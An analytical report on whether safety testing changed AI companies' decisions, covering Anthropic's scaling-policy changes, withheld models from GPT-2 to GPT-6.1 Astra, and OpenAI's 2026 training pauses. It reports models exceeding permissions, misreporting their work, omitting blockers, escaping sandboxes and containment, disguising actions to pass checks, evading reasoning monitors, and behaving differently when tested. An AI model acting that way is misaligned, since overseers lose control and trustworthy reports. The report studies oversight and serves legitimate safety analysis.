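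The policy allowed exceptions, however. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

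On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This matches the case in the invented example where staying out costs more than a loss-making run, except that Anthropic also considered the harm to safety.

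Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay highly capable models when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have adequate safeguards. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. By July, it had revised the policy four more times and still declined to commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

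Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results from its old policy. The policy had pushed the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But the thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

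Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, goes further in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something like the old policy. This looks like the version of the example in which the company spends 6 on safeguards in advance. Neither the essay nor the announcement mentions a training run that Anthropic dropped or shrank because of the policy, but that is only weak evidence that there was none.

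According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much, so declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The prospect of that damage seems to have affected how people wanted to read the results. This is also a form of anticipation, but it makes evaluations less reliable.

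The example implies that a company facing such a penalty would stop planning models that might cross the line, but Anthropic changed the rule instead. That counts against the idea that the pledge was holding back its most ambitious runs, although a law that Anthropic could not rewrite might have held them back. Karnofsky also writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that he does not expect them to make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own.

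Many readers had understood the pledge differently. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The same commenter argued that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

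Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their policies. They came to accept the change partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. If Anthropic's planners shared that doubt, the pledge to pause can't have deterred them much.

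What Anthropic did after February 2026 doesn't show clearly whether the pledge had influenced it. If it trained larger models, the pledge might have been holding it back, but cheaper computing or stronger competition could explain the same thing. If nothing changed, the pledge might never have mattered, or its influence might have faded earlier. Karnofsky had been pushing to change the pledge since February 2025, so staff who expected him to succeed could have stopped planning around a pause long before the official date.

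The company's first major decision after dropping the pledge was to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that dropping it had made the company more cautious. Later restraint would be no easier to interpret, because the whole industry was reacting to new events. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

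If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, Anthropic should now be more willing to report that a model has crossed a threshold. But the company changed the thresholds along with the policy. For automated AI research, it replaced two thresholds with one in February and had reworded that one by July. A rise in reported crossings could therefore come from the new definitions instead.

Comparing individual plans would be most informative. Suppose Anthropic had turned down a training run in 2025 because the forecast put it near the next safety level, then approved much the same run in 2026 with the same forecast. If its budget and the competition had also changed little, that would be good evidence that the pledge had stopped a model before anyone could test it.

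## Which finished models were kept from general release, and did testing decide it?

A finished model leaves more evidence than one that was never trained. It has test results and, if the public learns of the decision to withhold it, there is usually some explanation. The best-documented cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's first Claude in 2022, and two models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

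A company can stop, delay or restrict the release of a finished model. If it stops the release, the model never becomes generally available. If it delays the release, the same model comes out later than it otherwise would have. If it restricts access, only selected users get the model, or the public gets it with some abilities blocked. A model can move from one of these outcomes to another, as GPT-2 did.

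To judge whether testing decided the outcome, it helps to know whether the company already planned to launch the model, whether the test result came before the release decision, and how well other motives would explain the same choice.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, on February 14, 2019. It was trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word, and could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in a matching style. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, declined to publish the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. Instead it published a version with less than a tenth as many parameters, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

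OpenAI had tested GPT-2 on standard language tasks such as reading comprehension, and staff had read a good deal of its output. They estimated that it wrote something reasonable about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit. None of this measured whether GPT-2 would help anyone spread disinformation. The decision to withhold the full model seems to have rested on an argument about what people could do with fluent text, which anyone could have made after reading a few samples, without a formal evaluation.

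OpenAI also withheld GPT-2 because it wanted AI researchers to discuss when they should publish their models, though it said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Critics replied that the secrecy kept academics from studying the model and did little to stop a determined group from building a copy. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers were able to reproduce its results.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter one in August and the full model on November 5. Meanwhile, outside researchers ran tests much closer to the original worry. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also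 built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider this accurate enough to use alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

So the tests had more visible influence on the release than on the decision to withhold. This is an example of reassuring results helping a hesitant developer go ahead, though OpenAI might have released the full-size model whatever the Cornell ratings had been. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to make, and after that OpenAI was protecting very little by holding back the original.

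The public knew about this because OpenAI announced it. The full model came out less than nine months later, so its release was only delayed. Some outside researchers got access in the meantime.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A 2024 TIME profile of the company differed slightly, saying that training ended in the summer and that Anthropic waited because it needed to do more internal safety testing and did not want to set off a dangerous race.

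The difference in dates may mean little, since there is no sharp point at which a model is finished. Some independent evidence also supports the claim that Anthropic had such a model. In April 2022, its researchers published a paper on training an AI assistant to be helpful and harmless, and that assistant was clearly a forerunner of Claude.

The reasons are harder to check. One was a wish to do more testing, but neither account mentions a test that Claude failed. The concern about a race would have applied even if Claude had passed every test. When Anthropic explained why it later went ahead, it cited what competitors had released, not any improvement in Claude's behaviour. If Anthropic's explanation is true, it kept Claude off the market out of concern for safety, not because of an evaluation.

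Commercial reasons could have led to the same choice. Anthropic was about a year old, had a small staff and had never run a consumer product. A popular chatbot would have needed many of the expensive chips that the company was also using for research. Nobody outside the company knew in 2022 how much demand there would be, so waiting would have looked like a smaller commercial loss than it does now.

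Anthropic released Claude to customers on March 14, 2023, about a year after training the first version. It had published its explanation for the delay only six days earlier, when it stood to gain from being known as the company that could have released first but chose not to. The explanation may still be true, but documents from the summer of 2022 would be much better evidence than a statement made after ChatGPT's success.

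### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview far more thoroughly than OpenAI had tested GPT-2. Its security researchers tested it on Cybench and CyberGym, two collections of hacking problems, and on the Firefox 147 browser. Outside testers, including government organisations, examined it for cyber risks, loss of control, manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

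According to Anthropic, the decisive finding was the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Defenders can use this skill to find and repair flaws, but Anthropic concluded that it could also speed up attacks if the model were broadly available. It describes the decision to give the model only to a small number of partners as "based on these findings".

According to the footnote mentioned earlier, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. That is partly because Anthropic's assessment under the policy considered four sources of catastrophic risk (known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned models, and the automation of research) and did not treat cyberattacks as a separate category.

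In each of the four areas, Anthropic concluded that the risk remained low. It believed that its safeguards made the risk from known weapons very low, though not negligible. For new weapons, it expected the risk to stay low "even if we were to release the model for general availability". In one trial, participants with doctorates in biology used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and none produced a plan without critical flaws. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for its earlier models. It also found that Mythos Preview did not reach the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident of this than for any previous model. Anthropic could therefore apparently have released the model under its policy.

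The footnote refers only to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting legal requirements, which covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could do that much damage. But Anthropic does not mention this framework when it explains why it withheld the model, so the most natural reading is that it did so voluntarily, in response to what its testers found.

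Anthropic attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cyber capabilities, so other concerns may have contributed. On rare occasions, the model had taken actions it was clearly not allowed to take. Late in the evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. Anthropic may also have had business reasons, for instance if the model was expensive to run and the company did not have enough chips to serve millions of customers.

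It is hard to say what Anthropic would have done without the cyber tests. Mythos Preview was the first model it published a system card for but did not release generally, which suggests that it would normally have launched the model. However, survivorship bias weakens this comparison, since Anthropic may have quietly dropped other models. Anthropic had also expected the model to be very capable since early in training, so it might have been cautious even without detailed results. But it had not withheld earlier models because of their general capability, and the restrictions it chose closely fit the cyber findings.

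The partner programme, Project Glasswing, shows this fit because it allowed only cybersecurity work. If Anthropic had mainly been short of chips, it could have sold the same limited access to whoever paid most, for any purpose. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, which shows that it did not treat the restriction as permanent for models of this strength.

On September 3, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a delay of its own. According to OpenAI, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is close to how Anthropic had described Mythos Preview. Yet OpenAI released its model broadly and restricted access only to its most advanced cyber abilities.

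The two companies had similar findings but made different decisions. OpenAI may have had better safeguards by September, or a greater tolerance for risk. Software makers had also had several months to repair flaws, some of them with help from Mythos Preview. A finding of this kind does not by itself determine whether a model is released, but in both cases it seems to have changed the conditions of access.

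By November, these abilities had spread further. OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Sol, which OpenAI sells for everyday work, costs developers $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $10 per million of output.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

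GPT-6.1 Astra had the clearest launch plan of these models. OpenAI intended to introduce it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers, in October 2026, but cancelled the launch on September 28. Zeff (2026) first reported the cancellation in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and attributed it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised during internal testing.

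The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than the previous model in two areas. It was less honest, because it did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, because it would continue with a task without asking for permission and sometimes used external tools and services when this might be unsafe.

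These problems make each other worse. If an AI agent exceeds its instructions, a user who gets an accurate report can at least try to undo the damage, but a user who gets a false report may not know about it.

Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). According to Jain, the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence therefore seems to have been related to what made the model less safe. A model that gives up less easily will finish more tasks, but it may also look for a way around a restriction when it should stop and ask.

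There is fairly good evidence that testing decided this case. OpenAI had a product and an approximate launch date, and it called off the launch after its researchers reported specific problems. The decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Investors had also been reacting badly to news about the safety of AI models. These drawbacks make it somewhat less likely that OpenAI called off the launch for publicity.

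Still, the test results alone may not have caused the cancellation, and in a quieter month they might have led to a launch with a warning. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models a week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation, and technology companies were under pressure over how people could abuse their models. Another incident involving a new OpenAI model would have been especially damaging then.

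OpenAI also had a replacement on the way. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it would focus on the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable, and the next Astra model came out 50 days later. If the company already expected to release a replacement that soon, cancelling would have meant a few weeks of lost sales and some embarrassment. A moderately bad test result could be enough to cancel a model in that situation, though it might not have stopped one with no successor expected soon.

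It is also hard to tell how strict the standard for release was. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Jackson lists some of these attacks, which included using fake identities to deceive developers and posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on testing alignment, still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

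OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on the market and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered worse in two respects. This suggests that the company judged the new model at least partly by comparing it with the old one. Such a comparison can stop safety from declining between versions, but it doesn't show that either version is safe. If GPT-6 Astra had behaved worse, GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed with the same results.

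### What outside experts made of the cancellation

The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, collected responses the next day. Three of the academics quoted in its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but disagreed about what should follow.

Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had made its decision, and independent oversight so that such choices would not depend on a voluntary process. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two problems, and took staying in scope to mean that having a goal does not entitle a system to use every means that might help achieve it. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the decision one small step and thought enforceable rules mattered more than slowing down. Andrea Baronchelli, of City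 St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

Baronchelli's comparison supports the decision, but a carmaker could normally say how often the brakes had failed. Baronchelli acknowledged that the information released by then did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. Outsiders could therefore agree that OpenAI was right to withhold a model that fell below the company's own standard, but they could not tell how far short it fell.

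That distinction matters for judging the influence of the tests. Almost any company might have cancelled a model that failed badly, but if this one failed narrowly, OpenAI must have taken its own standard quite seriously or had other reasons for not launching. Jain's phrase suggests a narrow miss, but a company might also choose such a phrase to avoid alarming people.

Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but objected to the company being the one to decide. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Competitors with weaker models might also be less willing to wait. Jackson therefore wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. This would also leave a record of the decision outside the company, which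 none of the four cases has.

### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI cancelled the flagship model, not the whole GPT-6.1 series. It also sold a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and on October 26 it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum covers tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, so OpenAI was checking Terra for problems like those it had found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

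According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, Terra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. Customers who had been waiting for a better model in October got one for some kinds of work, though not the one OpenAI had planned.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same test at less than a third of the cost. The published results are mixed in the two areas Jain had named, where one would expect it to do clearly better if GPT-6.1 Astra had failed only because of its behaviour.

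OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests.

The new models were less honest than GPT-6 Astra in one respect. In two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which it calls blocker deception. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. But a model that omits the reason it could not finish a task gives an inaccurate account of its work, which is close to one of the faults that helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra from general release.

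OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently. Leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than inventing an action, GPT-6.1 Astra may have been dishonest much more often, and its tendency to exceed its permissions made any dishonesty more dangerous. Without both models' results on the same tests, we can't rule out that OpenAI's standard changed slightly between September and November, or that it accepted a regression in one area but not in two.

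GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. So a good score could mean either that OpenAI had corrected the behaviour or that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause.

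The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, arguing that a model that only matches its predecessor's score is probably less safe, because evaluations become more misleading as models improve and the models face harder challenges. The argument depends on how fast the tests become less reliable, which is hard to measure, but it is a reasonable objection to requiring only that a model do no worse than the last one. The stakes had also risen, because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research.

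### A stop or a delay?

Journalists described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in different ways from the start. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while the Associated Press called it a delay. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggested a delay, but the summary said that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. A researcher compiling cases from news reports could classify the same decision as either a cancellation or a delay.

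The case for calling GPT-6.1 Astra a stop is that OpenAI finished the model, tested it, found it inadequate and did not release it.

A version number is partly a marketing decision. If OpenAI had retrained the model for a few weeks and released it in November as GPT-6.1 Astra, everyone would have called that a delay. How much of the original model survives is a better guide to an evaluation's influence than whether the company changed the name. According to Jackson, OpenAI said it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably has the same pretraining and different post-training. If so, OpenAI discarded the post-training, which is cheaper and easier to repeat than pretraining.

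The interruption was also short. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on which day in October the cancelled model would have launched. This assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as useful as the cancelled model would have been, and that the cancellation did not affect the date of the later launch. OpenAI might have planned to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November anyway, in which case customers missed one version.

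On present evidence, the cancellation seems most accurately described as a delay with a redesign. It was not trivial, though, because many people would have used the model as an agent during those weeks, with access to their files and accounts, and the version they eventually got may have been less likely to exceed its instructions. The size of the benefit depends on how differently the two models behave, which can't be determined from launch dates.

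The choice of label can change the statistics a great deal. In the earlier invented example, companies made decisions about 40 models, and evaluations stopped 4 of them. Suppose that each of the 4 had a close successor among the 30 launches. Counting versions still gives 4 stops in 40 decisions, or 10%. Counting each of the 4 and its successor as one project gives 36 projects, with no stops and 4 delays, or 11%. Both counts are correct, although the first shows evaluations stopping a tenth of models and the second shows them stopping none.

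The other three cases raise the same difficulty. GPT-2 was a delay, since OpenAI eventually released the same model it had withheld. Claude in 2022 is usually called a delay too, but Anthropic kept developing it and released a different version a year later. Mythos Preview counts as restricted access because only partners received it, but the public later got a related model with safeguards.

The public waited less than nine months for something comparable to GPT-2, about a year at most for something comparable to Claude, around five months for much of what Mythos Preview could do, and less than two months for something comparable to GPT-6.1 Astra. A company's restraint did not keep a new level of capability off the market for long in any of these cases. A test can still be successful without doing so, because its purpose may be to gain time for better safeguards, and a few months can be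 enough for software makers to repair many flaws.

It therefore makes sense to record the cancelled version, the time until a comparable release and the changes made in between, instead of a single label. For Mythos Preview, the record would also include who had access and for what purpose.

### How strong is the evidence in each case?

GPT-6.1 Astra provides the best evidence that a test result can stop a planned launch, because the plan existed before the company announced the problem. The evidence from Mythos Preview is nearly as good. Anthropic's findings were more detailed and its restrictions matched them, but it is less certain that the company would otherwise have released the model to everyone. In both cases the explanation comes from the company itself.

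The grades in the table show only whether testing changed what the company did, not how dangerous the model was or whether the decision was right. GPT-2 has two rows because testing played a different part in the decision to withhold it than in the decision to release it.

| Decision | Relevant test result | Main rival explanation | What happened next | Evidence that testing decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
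| GPT-2 withheld, February 2019 | Fluent writing, but no direct test of misuse | Wish to start a debate about publication | Staged release | Weak |
| GPT-2 released in full, November 2019 | Only slightly more credible than the version already public | Others had already copied it | Full model public | Moderate |
| Claude held back, 2022 | None reported | Fear of a race; young company with no product | Launch in March 2023 | Not shown |
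| Claude Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | Found and exploited unknown software flaws on its own | Running costs; general caution about a very capable model | Partners only, then later models with safeguards | Fairly strong |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, September 2026 | Less honest about its actions and more likely to exceed its permissions than its predecessor | Political pressure after earlier incidents; successor nearly ready | GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later | Strong for this version, weak for any lasting effect on what the public could use |

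## Which training runs and internal uses were paused for safety?

A company can also stop work on a model long before it has anything to release. OpenAI did this several times in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run that had not yet begun. Not every such pause is a sign that evaluations matter, since a company may stop because a model did badly on a capability evaluation, but also because it broke out of a restricted environment or staff noticed bad behaviour while using it for ordinary work.

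OpenAI's pauses overlapped, and it described several of them only afterwards. The table lists them in order.

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably June or earlier | Staff access to a long-running model | Several weeks before July 20 | Behaviour seen in internal use |
| July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research | Gradually | Hugging Face attack |
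| Probably July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks | Hugging Face attack |
| August 7 | Work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of new security rules | Gradually | Capability evaluation |
| By August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 | Both the attack and the evaluation |
| September 20 | One training run | Never | Model reached the internet during training |
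| By September 25 | Other training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | October 1 | The same incident |

### The long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes what happened when staff began limited, monitored use of the model.

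Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. In another it disguised what it was doing to get past an automatic check, and wrote that it was doing so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, partly because they suited models that worked for shorter periods.

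OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, since each step may look acceptable even when the result would not be. The monitor can interrupt the session.

To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the misses minor. This is a fairly weak test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind and a rerun does not always reproduce the original behaviour. It is more reassuring that OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

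The original evaluations did not contribute to this pause. If OpenAI had relied on them alone, it might have given the model to more people. The new evaluations had some influence, because OpenAI used them to improve the model before letting staff use it again.

### After the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI stopped work because of what the models did during the test, and would presumably have done so whatever their scores.

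OpenAI described the response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). Immediately after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

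OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, tried to break into them, and extended the monitoring. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates this first halt to July. If that is right, the halt was over by mid-August, before OpenAI announced it.

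The pause was narrower than the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests. OpenAI mentioned no pause in pretraining, and after the two weeks it went back to smaller runs under stricter controls.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing work in future. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always accurately reflect what the model is trying to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning, Fortune reported. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power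 as running the models it covers.

### The evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

The restrictions that OpenAI announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) are the ones most clearly caused by a capability evaluation. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, as described earlier, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

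OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, including requirements for isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. By August 18, some training and evaluation of the model met the new rules, but a significant number of activities remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. It wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The reason for this hold is harder to say, because OpenAI cited both the attack and the evaluation as reasons for slowing down. It restarted the run on August 28, ten days after calling it "planned", so it is unclear whether any training took place before the hold.

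OpenAI imposed the first restrictions on code and internet tools immediately after the attack and before the August evaluation, so the evaluation cannot have caused them. But the attack does not explain why OpenAI set its strictest security level for Astra, which had played no part in the attack, or why OpenAI began to monitor all of Astra's tool use after August 7. The evaluation probably influenced those decisions.

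Further testing confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Astra scored 100% on a set of tasks based on known software flaws, but the answers may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another set from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

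In the same statement, OpenAI cleared the model for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of the disallowed hacking requests in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also used the Hugging Face attack to design a test in which models were given extremely difficult tasks and could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

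The attack had therefore led to a new evaluation, which then helped a model reach the market. The evaluation may not have been very reliable, since good behaviour in a test modelled on one incident may not carry over to other situations. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### The run that OpenAI abandoned

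On September 20, a research model in training was supposed to answer questions using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). The pause did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, as the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today) noted in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

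OpenAI's incident report links the wider pause to the escape on September 20, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) points out. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, and Condon reported the two together. The website incidents were separate from the escape, but disclosing them may have added to the pressure to stop.

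The length of the pause is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, which is correct if the count starts when OpenAI stopped the first run. The wider pause lasted six days if it began only when the company announced it.

OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones, 北京商报 reported, yet it responded with its broadest pause, probably because its controls had failed. The company had argued that the run was safe because the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect it if it did. Monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff should have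 stopped the run about two hours sooner under the August rule.

OpenAI decided not to resume the affected run. It planned to start a fresh one with more alignment training, even though the old run had already penalised this sort of escape. The old run is one of the few abandoned runs that the public knows about, and OpenAI gave safety as the reason for dropping it. How much OpenAI gave up depends on how far the run had progressed, since a company loses far more by dropping a run after two months than after two days.

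The pause also covered evaluations, presumably because testing a capable model can be as dangerous as training it. The pause was still in force when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, and it may have left too little time to retrain that model for an October launch.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Radar Digital reported that OpenAI moved to offline environments when it resumed training. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarised the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear.

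### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI had committed in writing to more than it did in August. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that once a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An appendix gives examples of suitable safeguards for the lower High level, but the framework set no standard for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

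Some AI safety experts were concerned that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have been Critical before anyone had tested Astra, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (July 25, 2026). One of the two conditions for that rating is the ability to carry out a new kind of attack without human guidance.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The claim about safeguards does not really answer the critics, because the framework measures what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses, so product safeguards don't affect whether it is Critical. The disagreement seems to depend on whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target and whether this was a new kind of attack. If the critics were right on both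 points, OpenAI should have stopped developing those models in July or shown that it already had a Critical standard.

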